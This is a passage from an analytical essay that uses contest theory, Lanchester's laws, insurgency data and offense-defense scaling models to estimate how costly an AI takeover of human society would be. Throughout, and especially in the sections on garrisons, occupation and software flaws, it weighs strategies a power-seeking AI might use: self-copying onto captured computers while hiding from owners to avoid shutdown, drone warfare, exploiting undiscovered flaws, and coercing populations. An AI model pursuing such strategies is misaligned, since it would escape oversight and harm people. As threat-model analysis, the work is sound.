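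A weaker attacker has to worry about provoking the defenders. If each unit costs the attacker 2 million, its equilibrium attack is 11 units, which cost 22 million and succeed one time in three. If it moves first, it cuts the attack to about 6 units. The defenders respond by cutting their own effort from 22 units to 19, and the attacker's expected gain rises from 11 million to 12.5 million, although it now wins only one time in four. The defenders also gain. A weak power-seeking AI would therefore have a reason to keep its attacks small, while a strong one would have a reason to display overwhelming force.

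### Does the discouragement effect depend on the formula?

In the standard account of discouragement, the underdog cuts its effort because it is unlikely to win, the favorite then eases off too, and total effort falls. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that this account has no robust theoretical foundation, at least for contests in which both sides move once and at the same time. They found essentially only one widely used model that fits it exactly, and the ratio form with a multiplier for ability is a version of that model. In one of their counterexamples, luck is uniformly distributed and each unit of effort is harder to supply than the last. If one of two equally matched sides becomes twice as strong as the other, it doubles its effort while the weaker side halves its own, and total effort rises by a quarter.

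In that example the underdog still retreats. Under the difference form, with a prize of $1 billion and k = 0.04 (again an illustration, with effort in millions of dollars), the defenders' best response is to spend $91 million more than the attacker until the attack reaches about $883 million. This keeps the attacker's chance of winning at 2.6 percent. Beyond $883 million, the defense would cost more than the zinc they can expect to save, so they abandon it entirely. An attacker that could afford only $800 million would therefore meet more resistance with every dollar it added, while one that could afford and commit $900 million would meet none.

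In the ratio form's equilibrium, neither of two contestants can surrender completely in this way. In Ewerhart's analysis of the difference form, submission is one of four possible equilibria, along with peace, insurgency and war. Under both formulas, a large enough attack can end resistance when the prize is finite, but defenders wind down gradually in the ratio form, whereas in the difference form they fight to the limit and then stop.

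Evidence from sport is also mixed. Drugov and Ryvkin cite studies in which a star's presence made rivals perform worse in golf and chess, and others in which it made them perform better in sprinting and swimming.

### Why the poorer side fights harder

The zinc model treats money spent on fighting as gone. A state or an AI company would otherwise have used that money to produce something, and this alternative use changes who fights hardest. According to Hirshleifer's *The Paradox of Power* (1991), poorer contestants often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have good reason to put relatively more into the struggle.

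Garfinkel and Skaperdas work through a simple version. Each side divides its resources between arms and production, and the winner takes everything both sides produce. If both are equally productive, each puts m/(m + 1) times their average resources into arms. Suppose one side has 100 and the other 50, with m = 1. The average is 75, so each side puts 37.5 into arms, which is 37.5 percent of the rich side's resources and 75 percent of the poor side's. Each then has an equal chance of winning the remaining 75, for an expected 37.5. Without conflict they would have had 100 and 50, so the rich side loses 62.5 on average and the poor side 12.5.

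The poorer side fights harder because it has less production of its own to sacrifice and more of the other side's to capture. In the strong form of what Hirshleifer called the paradox of power, the two sides end up with equal shares despite their unequal resources. In the weak form, the gap between their shares is narrower than the gap between their resources.

The strong form holds only if the poorer side has enough resources to match the richer side's arms. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, this means its resources must exceed m/(m + 2) of the richer side's. This threshold is 20 percent at m = 0.5, a third at m = 1, half at m = 2 and 71 percent at m = 5. Below it, the poorer side puts everything it has into arms and can't add more. As an illustration, the next table extends their model to a rich side with 100 units of resources and a poor side with 10, which gives the rich side 91 percent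 of the total.

| Decisiveness (m) | Share of resources the rich side puts into arms | Rich side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 70% |
| 2 | 23% | 85% |
| 3 | 22% | 91% |
| 4 | 20% | 94% |

At m = 1, the poor side has a 30 percent chance of winning with 9 percent of the resources. At m = 3 the advantage of fighting harder disappears, and above m = 3 the rich side's chance of winning exceeds its share of the resources. This matches Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough. In an indecisive struggle, an AI with few resources would therefore be more dangerous than expected from its budget, and so would a small group of humans resisting an AI that had already won most of the world's wealth.

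*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the paradox in 24 experiments with 279 people and found support for it.

Productivity has a similar effect. If two sides have equal resources but one is four times as productive, then at m = 1 the productive side arms half as much and wins only a third of the time, because it gives up four times as much output for each unit it diverts to arms. The model assumes that the productive side is no better at making weapons. Under that assumption, an AI that was extremely good at making other things would have more to lose from fighting and might be outfought by less productive humans. But if an AI wrote both useful software and intrusion software a hundred times faster than people, it would give up no more output than they would for the same amount of arms.

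### When the standoff breaks down

In these models the two sides can go on arming against each other indefinitely. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asked when such a standoff lasts. He defined anarchy as a system in which everyone can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Anarchy can be orderly, with each contestant balancing production against fighting, but it can also dissolve into a formless state he called amorphy, or into a more organized system such as a hierarchy, in which one party dominates.

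Anarchy survives when extra fighting effort has strongly diminishing returns, which means that m is low, and everyone's income stays above the minimum they need to remain viable. In the simple model of arms and production, a higher m leads both sides to spend more on arms, which leaves them less income. When the sides are equal, each expects an income of 1/(m + 1) of its resources, or half of them at m = 1, a third at m = 2 and a sixth at m = 5. A state that needed a quarter of its resources to feed its people and keep its government running couldn't survive a standoff with an equal opponent at any m above 3.

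An attacker has to keep spending resources to match the defenders for as long as the standoff lasts. If the attacker comes to dominate a hierarchy, the defenders have stopped contesting its control, and it no longer has to match them.

The value of m at which the standoff breaks down is disputed. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, notes that the breakdown in Hirshleifer's model is abrupt and comes somewhere above m = 1. That model treats each side as a single actor. When Hausken instead modeled each side as a group whose members are tempted to leave the fighting to others, the standoff also remained stable at larger values of m. Defenders who cooperate badly are weaker, but a group of AI systems that cooperates badly would also be slower to arm itself to the point of collapse.

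### What people do in the laboratory

The calculations above assume that people respond in the way that benefits them most. Experimenters have tested this assumption many times, usually with a lottery contest. Each participant gets some money, spends part of it on lottery tickets and keeps the rest, and one ticket wins the prize. This contest is the ratio form with m = 1.

Edward Millner and Michael Pratt ran the first such experiment in 1989. They paired people to compete for $8. In equilibrium, each would have spent $2, a quarter of the prize, but they spent $2.24 on average. Later experiments found much more overspending. Sheremeta's *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013) reviewed 30 studies, 28 of which found statistically significant overspending. The median study found spending 72 percent above equilibrium, and overspending in the 28 ranged from 10 to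 256 percent. In some studies, participants lost money on average.

The median is too high for a contest between two sides, because overspending grows with the number of contestants. One experiment found overspending of 30 percent with two players, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. Sheremeta used a regression on the 30 studies to estimate overspending of about 22 percent for two players who each start with as much money as the prize is worth.

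Even this overspending would reduce an attacker's expected gain. If the zinc's defenders overspent by 22 percent, putting in 30.5 million instead of 25 million, the most that an equally efficient attacker could expect to gain would fall from 25 million to 20 million. At 72 percent, it would fall to 12 million. The defenders would also lose by overspending, but much less than the attacker.

It is less clear why people overspend. Some enjoy winning. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40 percent of participants still paid to compete for it. Others make mistakes, and people with more money can make more expensive ones. In a four-person contest with equilibrium spending of 22.5 per person, participants spent an average of 29.3 when they had 60 to spend and 21.0 when they had 40. More money may not always increase overspending, however. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in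 contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) reports that, in the pooled data, overspending first rises and then falls as participants have more money relative to the prize. Wrong guesses about the opponent can't explain overspending. In an equal contest, anyone who expects the opponent to spend more or less than the equilibrium amount does best by spending less than that amount.

Underdogs do seem to become discouraged, though favorites often don't relax. March and Sahm had 192 people play 30 rounds each, competing for 200 points in the first 20 rounds and for 1,000 points in the last 10. In half of the sessions, one member of each pair got two tickets per point and the other got one. These are the average efforts after participants had gained some experience:

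| | Prize of 200 | Prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal strength, in theory | 50 | 250 |
| Equal strength, observed | 60 | 260 |
| Unequal strength, in theory (both players) | 44 | 222 |
| Weaker player, observed | 54 | 191 |
| Stronger player, observed | 59 | 259 |

In theory, both players should have cut their effort by 11 percent. The weaker players cut theirs by 10 percent for the small prize and 27 percent for the large one, while the stronger players hardly changed theirs. The weaker players' cut for the small prize was statistically significant only after March and Sahm controlled for personal characteristics. March and Sahm suggest that favorites expect to win and put in more effort to avoid disappointment. They also cite an experiment in which both sides cut back when one was four times as strong as the other. When the stakes are high, defenders who see that they are outmatched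 may therefore give up more readily than the theory implies. But these participants could lose only a few euros, so the results are weak evidence about people fighting for their lives.

Other experiments let one side move first. In Shogren and Baik's *Favorites and Underdogs* (1992), favorites who moved first committed more than the equilibrium amount, as Dixit had predicted, and underdogs often chose the best response. But Sheremeta's *Experimental Research on Contests* (2018) reports that in later work, people who move second often try to equalize the chances of winning instead of maximizing their expected gain. Defenders who did this would match the attacker unit for unit, so the attacker could never get better than an even chance until the defenders ran out of money.

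The attackers and defenders in these experiments were all people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) found no published study that compares language models with people in such contests. It hypothesizes that human choices in strategic games include a systematic component, beyond the calculation of payoffs, that language models lack. If that is right, human defenders might overspend while an AI attacker does not.

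## Does a stronger attacker pay less for each victory?

In the contests described so far, an attacker never recovers the resources it uses, even if it wins. That is true of bribes and lawyers' fees but only partly true of armies, because soldiers and machines that survive one battle can fight in the next. An army loses only what is destroyed in the fighting, and a larger force may lose less. But a conqueror also has to fight farther from home and hold what it takes, and both get harder as it expands.

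### Lanchester's two laws

Lanchester's equations of combat, which came up earlier as the extreme case of a decisive contest, also predict how many fighters the winner loses. Let A and D now be the numbers of fighters on each side. In one kind of fighting, everyone can aim at any enemy in range, so each side's losses per minute depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dA/dt = −δD and dD/dt = −αA

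Here α and δ are the rates at which one attacker and one defender put enemies out of action, so αA² − δD² stays constant during the battle. This is Lanchester's square law. If the weapons are equal and the defenders fight to the last, √(A² − D²) attackers survive.

In the other kind of fighting, each fighter either can engage only one enemy at a time, as in a line of swordsmen, or fires blindly into an area. Extra attackers then either wait their turn or give the defenders' blind fire more to hit. Here αA − δD stays constant, which is the linear law. With equal weapons, the attacker loses one fighter for each defender killed, however large the attacking force is.

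The table shows the attacker's losses in defeating 100 defenders when both sides have equal weapons. The middle column uses an exponent of 1.5, a compromise that some analysts prefer because modern battles mix both kinds of fighting.

| Attackers | Losses, square law | Losses, exponent 1.5 | Losses, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
| 500 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
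| 1,000 | 5 | 21 | 100 |

Under the square law, a larger force puts the defenders out of action sooner, so they have less time to shoot back. Once the attacker is much larger than the defenders, doubling its force halves its losses. In the earlier equilibrium with unequal costs, a more efficient attacker also spent less, but only because the defenders reduced their effort, whereas under the square law they do less damage even though they fight just as hard.

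Under the square law, the attacker's losses also grow faster than the defense. An attacker of 1,000 loses 5 fighters against 100 defenders, 20 against 200, 83 against 400 and 400 against 800, so each doubling of the defense multiplies the losses by at least four. Under the linear law, the losses only double. The square law therefore makes the attacker's losses depend heavily on whether the defenders fight together. The attacker loses 51 fighters in total if it meets ten groups of 100 one after another, but all 1,000 if it meets the ten groups at once.

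Quality also matters less, relative to numbers, under the square law than under the linear law. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) explains that under the square law, an army must be four times as effective per soldier to hold off an army twice as large. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out that a few more soldiers can make up for poor skills under the square law but not under the linear law. Suppose an AI has 100 combat drones, each 100 times as effective as a human defender, and faces 1,000 defenders. The square law predicts that both sides wipe each other out, while the linear law predicts that the AI loses only 10 drones. An AI that could mass-produce mediocre drones would therefore do better where the square law holds, and one that could build only a few excellent drones would do better where the linear law holds.

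### Which law do real battles follow?

The linear law suits hand weapons and indirect fire such as shelling, and the square law suits direct fire, according to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025). *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) adds a mixed case, in which the attacker fires into an area while the defenders aim at individual soldiers. An army fighting guerrillas is roughly in this position, because the guerrillas can see the soldiers without being seen.

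The attacker loses many more fighters in the mixed case. Suppose 100 hidden defenders aim at attackers who have to fire blindly. Each attacker's fire is at first a tenth as deadly as a defender's, and it becomes less deadly as fewer defenders remain to be hit. The attacker then needs about 450 fighters to win. With 1,000 it loses 106, about twenty times the 5 it would lose if it could see its targets. Its losses still fall as its force grows, to 51 with 2,000 fighters.

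Neither law fits the record well. Researchers have applied Lanchester's equations to the Second World War battles of Iwo Jima, Kursk and the Ardennes, and more recently to the war in Ukraine. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* calls the results for particular battles unsatisfactory and attributes this to the many chance events in combat. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) found that the square law predicted the daily strength of the German force at Kursk worse than a simple average would have. The square law did better for the American force on Iwo Jima. Finding failures in the square law helps the paper's case for a rival model, but other researchers have found them too. *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* (Horwood, MacKay and Price, 2014) reports that air combat doesn't follow the square law either.

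The fit is poor partly because large armies never have all their troops in action at once. The battle database discussed earlier also showed only a weak link between troop numbers and victory. A large force probably loses less per victory where it can use its weapons against the enemy, but the reduction is likely to be smaller than the square law predicts.

### Distance

The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in 1962 that a country can use less of its strength against a more distant target. He called this the loss-of-strength gradient. An army far from home must use part of its force to move supplies and guard the route, although bases near the target reduce the loss.

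Combined with the square law, the gradient means that an attacker loses many more fighters when it wins far from home. Suppose it has 1,000 fighters at home, and the number it can use halves with every 1,000 kilometers. It loses 5 fighters defeating 100 defenders at home, 10 at 1,000 kilometers, 21 at 2,000 and 50 at 3,000. At 4,000 kilometers it can use only about 63 fighters, and it loses the battle.

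Boulding later thought that cheap transport, aircraft and missiles were making distance less important. Kieran Webb disputed this in 2007, arguing that air power had not replaced ground forces stationed nearby and that transport might not stay easy. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) examined 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Before 1918, states were somewhat less likely to win when the fighting was far from their capital, though the effect was only weakly significant. The study found no effect after 1918. This fits Boulding's later view, but the data include only wars that took place, and states may avoid distant wars they expect to lose.

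How much strength an AI loses with distance depends on what it is sending. It can send software to another continent almost as easily as to the next room, but drones, fuel and spare parts are harder to move that far. An AI could therefore break into computers everywhere and still be unable to take physical control of the buildings that house them.

### Garrisons and reinvested gains

After winning a battle, an attacker usually has to leave some of its force behind. It may also gain resources for the next battle, such as recruits, factories or money. Spanish conquerors in the Americas, for example, relied heavily on local allies. Whether expansion gets easier or harder depends on whether the attacker gains more than it leaves behind.

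To illustrate, take an attacker with 1,000 fighters that meets groups of 100 defenders one after another under the square law.

| What each conquest requires and supplies | Losses in 1st battle | Losses in 5th | Losses in 9th | Field force after nine conquests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No garrison, no recruits | 5 | 5 | 5 | 954 |
| Garrison of 100, no recruits | 5 | 9 | 54 | 67, too few for the ninth garrison |
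| Garrison of 100, but 150 recruits | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1,411 |

In the second row, the attacker wins every battle and still runs out of troops. It loses only 133 fighters in combat but ties down 800 in garrisons. The defenders are no stronger at the end than at the start, but the attacker is weaker, so it loses more than ten times as many fighters in the ninth victory as in the first. In the third row, the attacker gains more troops from each conquest than it loses in combat and leaves in garrisons, so it grows and loses slightly fewer fighters in each successive victory.

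The attacker's force therefore stays about the same size when a conquest supplies as many fighters as it takes to win and hold. For an AI that breaks into computers, the recruits could be copies of itself running on the captured machines, and the garrison could be the effort needed to keep the owners from noticing the copies and shutting them down. If hiding takes little effort, the AI's position resembles the third row until it runs out of machines that are easy to capture.

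### How often the stronger side wins

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) found that the weaker side won nearly 30 percent of the wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was much more powerful. If greater strength made conquest steadily easier, the stronger side should have won nearly all of these wars. The paper measured power by multiplying a state's population by the size of its armed forces. To allow for the stronger side's commitments elsewhere, it halved that side's score, and included a war if the halved score was still at least five times the weaker side's.

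The stronger side has also become less successful. The second column of the table comes from Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book, as summarized in the French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013). The third column comes from the 2001 article, whose sample and final year differ slightly.

| Period | Stronger side won | Wars with opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88% | 6% |
| 1850–1899 | 80% | 10% |
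| 1900–1949 | 65% | 16% |
| 1950–1999 | 49% | 22% |

Arreguín-Toft attributes the trend to strategy. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, as in a pitched battle. An indirect strategy tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight, as guerrillas do by wearing down an invader, or as a strong state does by attacking civilians. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger side won 76 percent of the time, and the wars lasted 2.7 years on average. When they used opposite approaches, the weaker side won 63 percent of the time, and the average war lasted 4.9 years. In the Vietnam War, the United States had about ten times as many people and soldiers as North Vietnam. It repeatedly destroyed the North's regular units in open battle, so the North moved more of its resources into guerrilla war.

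The Russian conquest of the Caucasus shows how a strong state can overcome such a strategy. From 1830, fighters in Chechnya ambushed Russian columns and retreated into the beech forests. The Russians eventually cut down so much of the forest that they could bring heavy artillery within range of the mountain strongholds, and resistance collapsed in 1859. In Lanchester's terms, they turned hidden defenders into visible ones, but it took almost thirty years.

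Multiplying population by armed forces exaggerates the gap in power, because a state with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers counts as ten times as powerful. Arreguín-Toft also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. Strategy explains little of the decline in the stronger side's success rate. If each kind of matchup had kept its average win rate, the growing share of opposite strategies would have lowered the stronger side's success rate by about 6 percentage points, but it fell by 39.

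### Why occupiers began to lose

Lyall and Wilson offer another explanation. They criticize Arreguín-Toft for combining several types of war, choosing an arbitrary threshold of power and not controlling for other influences. Their own data cover only guerrilla wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They count a state as winning if it destroys the insurgent organization or ends the war without political concessions. By this standard, great powers defeated 81 percent of insurgencies before the First World War and 40 percent afterwards. For other states, the figures were 80 percent and 33 percent.

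Lyall and Wilson attribute the decline mainly to vehicles. Until the First World War, armies took most of their supplies from the people around them, often by force. Soldiers learned the local languages and rivalries in the process, which helped them tell insurgents from civilians. A mechanized army brings its fuel, spare parts and food from home and lives on isolated bases, so it knows less about whom to punish or reward. When it punishes the wrong people, it drives others to join the insurgents.

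After 1918, the expected probability of victory was 50 percent lower for the most mechanized armies in the data than for the least mechanized, though the margin of error ran from 7 to 89 percent. It was 87 percent lower when insurgents had substantial outside support, and 59 percent lower for foreign occupiers. Before 1918, states with a larger share of the world's military and economic power were more likely to win. After 1918, that advantage was no longer statistically significant.

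The correlation with vehicles doesn't prove that they caused the decline, since mechanization spread at the same time as nationalism and mass literacy. Lyall and Wilson probably missed some nineteenth-century insurgencies, particularly those that states wiped out, so the true decline may be steeper. The decline is less steep if victory means only military success. In *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, Enterline and Magagnoli studied 66 insurgencies against foreign powers and found that the foreign power succeeded militarily in 72 percent of cases before 1946 and 48 percent after the Second World War.

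All three studies measure how often strong states win, which is only indirect evidence about costs. A state may withdraw because a territory isn't worth holding, even if it has the resources to stay. Such withdrawals still support the idea that the costs of holding territory have risen relative to its value, at least where the population can support guerrillas.

### What conquerors took from industrial countries

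Many scholars concluded from such wars that conquering a modern nation no longer pays. The political scientist Peter Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, disagreed, arguing that ruthless invaders can suppress opposition and force the defeated society to cooperate. Liberman examined five cases:

- the German occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War
- the occupation of Germany's Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24
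- the Japanese empire from 1910 to 1945
- the Nazi occupation of western Europe
- the Soviet empire in eastern Europe

Richer societies have more to take, and Liberman argued that they also give an occupier more ways to apply pressure. Conquest was unprofitable in Belgium and in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, and Liberman attributed this to the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness.

France under Nazi occupation is the most striking example. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, give the payments that the French government made to Germany:

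| Year | Payments as a share of French GDP |
|---|---|
| 1940 (part of the year) | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part of the year) | 27.9% |

Adjusted for inflation, the total came to 111 percent of France's 1939 GDP. The GDP figures are rough and leave out a large black market, so the true shares were somewhat lower. Germany officially charged France for the cost of the occupation but set the charge far above that cost. Germany left the collaborating Vichy government to raise the money, which kept down what Germany itself spent on extracting it.

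Germany reinvested these gains in the war. According to Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War*, foreign funds covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs. A considerable share of the French payments went to the war on the Eastern Front, and by 1943 half of the French workforce was employed in the German war effort. But Germany could not take everything. Dutch farmers produced 20 to 25 percent of their output in secret. Occhino and colleagues found that the burden on France made its economy shrink rapidly, so heavy extraction in one year left less to take in the next.

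In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Brooks raises several objections to Liberman's conclusion. Liberman's accounts leave out the cost of conquering the territory and any retaliation by other states, and Liberman accepts that conquest usually doesn't pay once these are included. In the illustration above, this would be like comparing the recruits with the garrison without counting the battle.

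Brooks also suspects selection bias. The sample includes only countries that an invader conquered and started to extract wealth from, and a population that resists invasion fiercely would probably resist occupation too. France fell quickly in 1940 and was then fairly easy to exploit, while Britain, which Germany never conquered, might have been much harder.

The Soviet empire, the only case after 1945, is also the least convincing. Brooks cites an estimate by the research organization RAND that the empire cost as much as 3 percent of Soviet national product in 1980, nearly two thirds of it in eastern Europe. As late as 1988, a report put the annual subsidy to the eastern European allies at $17 billion. Brooks adds that the most advanced economies have since become harder to exploit, because production is spread over many countries and depends more on knowledge. An occupier gains less from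 seizing a factory whose parts, partners and designs are elsewhere than from seizing a steel mill.

Liberman's evidence still shows that an occupation can be profitable despite popular resistance. Germany's occupation of France came close to the third row of the garrison table for several years, and the French government did much of the work of controlling the country.

### Which of these costs would an AI face?

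None of these occupiers was an AI, so the evidence carries over only where the causes of their costs would apply to one.

Casualty aversion probably wouldn't hold back an AI as it may hold back states. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that big nations lose small wars because they have little at stake, so a weary public or rival elites eventually force them to withdraw. An AI has no voters and can restore lost copies from a backup. If defeat meant deletion, it would also have as much at stake as the defenders. But this advantage may be small, because it isn't clear that casualty aversion has prevented many state victories. If it had, democracies, which answer to voters, should do badly against insurgents. Lyall and Wilson found such a pattern only after 1945, and Yuri Zhukov, using almost 200 insurgencies since 1804, found that democracies were more likely to succeed. An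 AI that depended on human soldiers or contractors would still have to persuade them to take risks.

It is harder to judge whether an AI would lack local knowledge. It could speak every local language and read millions of intercepted messages, which might tell it more than a nineteenth-century army learned by requisitioning grain. If it could identify the hidden defenders in the earlier illustration, its losses would fall from 106 to 5. But an army of drones would be the most mechanized force in history. In Lyall and Wilson's account, people inform on insurgents when they trust the occupier to protect them, and soldiers earn that trust by living nearby and sharing the danger. An AI would depend on such informants to find insurgents who stayed away from phones and cameras.

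An AI would also depend on local labor for as long as it needed people to run power stations, repair machines and make chips. Workers can strike or sabotage equipment, and an AI that killed or terrorized them would disrupt its own supplies. But the French case suggests that a ruthless occupier can get a great deal of work out of a conquered population, especially if it leaves a local government in place. Brooks's point about knowledge would apply less to an AI that could do the engineers' work itself. If robots could do the physical work as well, the AI would no longer need the population's cooperation and would lose its main practical reason for restraint. Arreguín-Toft notes that guerrilla warfare depends on some moral restraint by the attacker, because the guerrillas leave their families and farms within its reach.

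People would probably resent occupation by an AI at least as much as occupation by another country. But outside support for defenders requires a place the attacker doesn't control. While an AI held only part of the world, other states could arm and shelter the people resisting it. If it came to control nearly all of the world, the last defenders would have nowhere to retreat to and nobody to supply them, so they might be the easiest to defeat.

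## When does growing investment on both sides favour the defender?

Better technology usually reaches both sides of a conflict. The ratio form predicts that if an AI and its opponents each became ten times as capable, the odds would stay the same, but in many real conflicts they change. When an attack can succeed only at a limited number of points, growth on both sides tends to help the attacker at first, and then the defenders once they can cover nearly every point.

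### What the balance measures

Scholars of war call the relative ease of attack and defense the offense-defense balance. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978 that it can mean either how effective a dollar spent on attack is against a dollar spent on defense, or how much a side gains by striking first. Jack Levy objected in 1984 that the concept was too vague to be useful. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later narrowed it by treating the gain from striking first separately. They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker needs $3 million of troops to overcome $1 million of troops, the balance is 3:1.

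Even with this definition, the balance depends on the opponents, the goal and the direction of attack. An essay on the blog The Course Correct illustrates this with invented countries. To seize half of mountainous Nationplace, its neighbor Countryland must spend three times as much as the defenders. To seize all of it, Countryland need only match their spending, because Nationplace has too few people to hold its whole territory. Nationplace, however, can take half of flat, exposed Countryland for a sixth of what it would cost to defend. Similarly, an AI might need few resources to steal a company's data but many to hold its factories.

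The balance also depends on how much the two sides invest, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show. (This is Ben Garfinkel, a different author from the Garfinkel of Garfinkel and Skaperdas.) Anyone who describes the balance as a fixed 3:1 is assuming that if $3 million overcomes $1 million, then $6 million overcomes $2 million. The ratio form makes the same assumption. Garfinkel and Dafoe start instead from a general function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect from effort A against effort D, and derive two measures from it:

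- **Ratio-for-success:** the defenders' effort divided by the smallest effort that lets the attacker expect a chosen degree of success.
- **Success-from-a-ratio:** the success the attacker can expect when the two efforts stand in a chosen ratio, such as one to one.

A higher value of either measure means attack is easier. Both can change as the defenders increase their effort and the attacker matches the increase. Garfinkel and Dafoe call a rise followed by a fall offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

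### Breaking through a line

Their first model concerns an army that tries to break through a front. The attacker chooses where to strike, and the defenders can't predict where, so they spread their troops evenly. Troops behind cover have an advantage, so the attacker needs a larger force than theirs wherever it breaks through. But each point has room for only so many soldiers and vehicles before they get in each other's way.

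Garfinkel and Dafoe use a front with ten points, a required advantage of two to one, and room for one unit of force at each point. Their formula gives these results:

| Defenders' force | Force that gets through if the attacker has the same | Force the attacker needs to get one unit through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4.5 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | No force is enough |

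One unit of defenders spread evenly over ten points puts only a tenth of a unit at each, so an attacker that sends a full unit to one point loses little. Five units of defenders put half a unit at each point. The attacker would then need more than one unit at a single point, and there is no room for that many. The defenders have reached saturation, meaning that they cover the attack surface (the set of points where an attack could succeed) so well that more attacking effort gains nothing.

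Military thinkers had noticed this before. Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that a defender needs a minimum density of troops along a front, below which an attacker can concentrate on the gaps. A much more complicated model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also predicts that growing forces on both sides help the attacker at first and then the defender as they grow further.

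Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in two campaigns of the Second World War. France fortified part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line but left the Belgian frontier open, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap. With twice the resources on both sides, France might have closed it. In 1944 the Allies misled Germany into spreading its troops along the French coast, then landed in Normandy. They were already crowding at least one beach, so they could hardly have used many more troops there, whereas a much larger German army could have guarded every plausible landing site. Both examples depend on guesses about wars that never happened, so they illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence for it.

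### Searching for software flaws

The second model is closer to what an AI might do. It concerns zero days, which are software flaws that the developers and users don't know about. Attackers search for flaws to exploit, and defenders search for flaws to repair. Suppose a system has N flaws. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left, and the two sides' finds are unrelated. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders have missed:

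expected usable flaws = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

With ten flaws, the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws when each side puts in 1 unit of effort, 2.5 at 5 units, 0.9 at 9 units and none at 10. When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaw, so nearly everything the attacker finds is usable. Beyond 5 units each, the attacker loses more from the defenders' extra repairs than it gains from its own extra finds.

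The attacker needs an effort of N/(N − D) to expect one usable flaw. The table shows this effort for ten flaws and for a thousand. The middle column illustrates the case where both sides use the same tool and find the ten flaws in the same order.

| Defenders' effort | Ten flaws, unrelated finds | Ten flaws, same order | 1,000 flaws, unrelated finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 1.005 |
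| 8 | 5 | 9 | 1.008 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 1.009 |
| 10 | No effort is enough | No effort is enough | 1.010 |

In the ratio form, each unit of defense adds the same amount to the effort the attacker needs. Here the first five units of defense together add 1 to the effort needed to find a usable flaw, and the ninth unit alone adds 5. The resistance claim therefore holds in a stronger form than before, but the diminishing-returns claim doesn't hold. Against a defense of 5, each usable flaw takes 2 units of effort to find until the attacker has found all five, and then none are left.

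If a system has 1,000 flaws and the defender finds 9, the attacker needs less than 1 percent more effort to find a usable one. The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so searching for them does little to keep attackers out. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the best study of rediscovery supports his premise, though not conclusively. In their model, his conclusion holds while defenders have found only a small share of the flaws. When a system has many flaws, missing even a small share matters. If each side found 990 of 1,000, the attacker could expect about ten usable ones.

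Automated tools could speed up both sides' searches, which helps the attacker until the defenders approach saturation. But the two sides' tools may also find the same flaws more often than human experts do, which helps the defenders whether or not they are near saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. In the table, the price of a flaw at a defense of 5 triples when both sides use the same tool.

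Defenders can also be more exposed than an expected number suggests. Suppose that one usable flaw is enough to take over a network, and that each side finds exactly nine of the ten flaws at random. There is then a 90% chance that the attacker has found the one flaw the defenders missed. If each side finds five, the attacker is almost certain to have a way in. A bank that loses a little money through each flaw gets safer with each repair, but an operator that can't survive a single break-in is only a little safer until it has repaired nearly all of its flaws.

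### Speed and insight

In the ratio form, an attacker whose dollars were a thousand times as effective as the defenders' could treat resistance as negligible. It couldn't do so against a saturated surface, because even an AI that found all ten flaws in a second would have nothing to use if the defenders had already repaired them.

An AI that could find flaws the defenders can't recognize would be in a better position. Suppose the defenders' tools will never reveal two of the ten flaws. The price of a usable flaw then rises no higher than 5, however much the defenders spend. People who expect a superintelligent AI to win easily could accept the model and still expect the AI to find flaws that the defenders can't. Their opponents would have to show that defenders with somewhat weaker tools could find nearly every flaw a stronger attacker could, or could remove flaws without finding each one.

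### What saturation requires

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce OD-scaling:

- At any single point, a full defensive effort defeats the attack.
- With enough investment, the defenders can make a full effort at every point.
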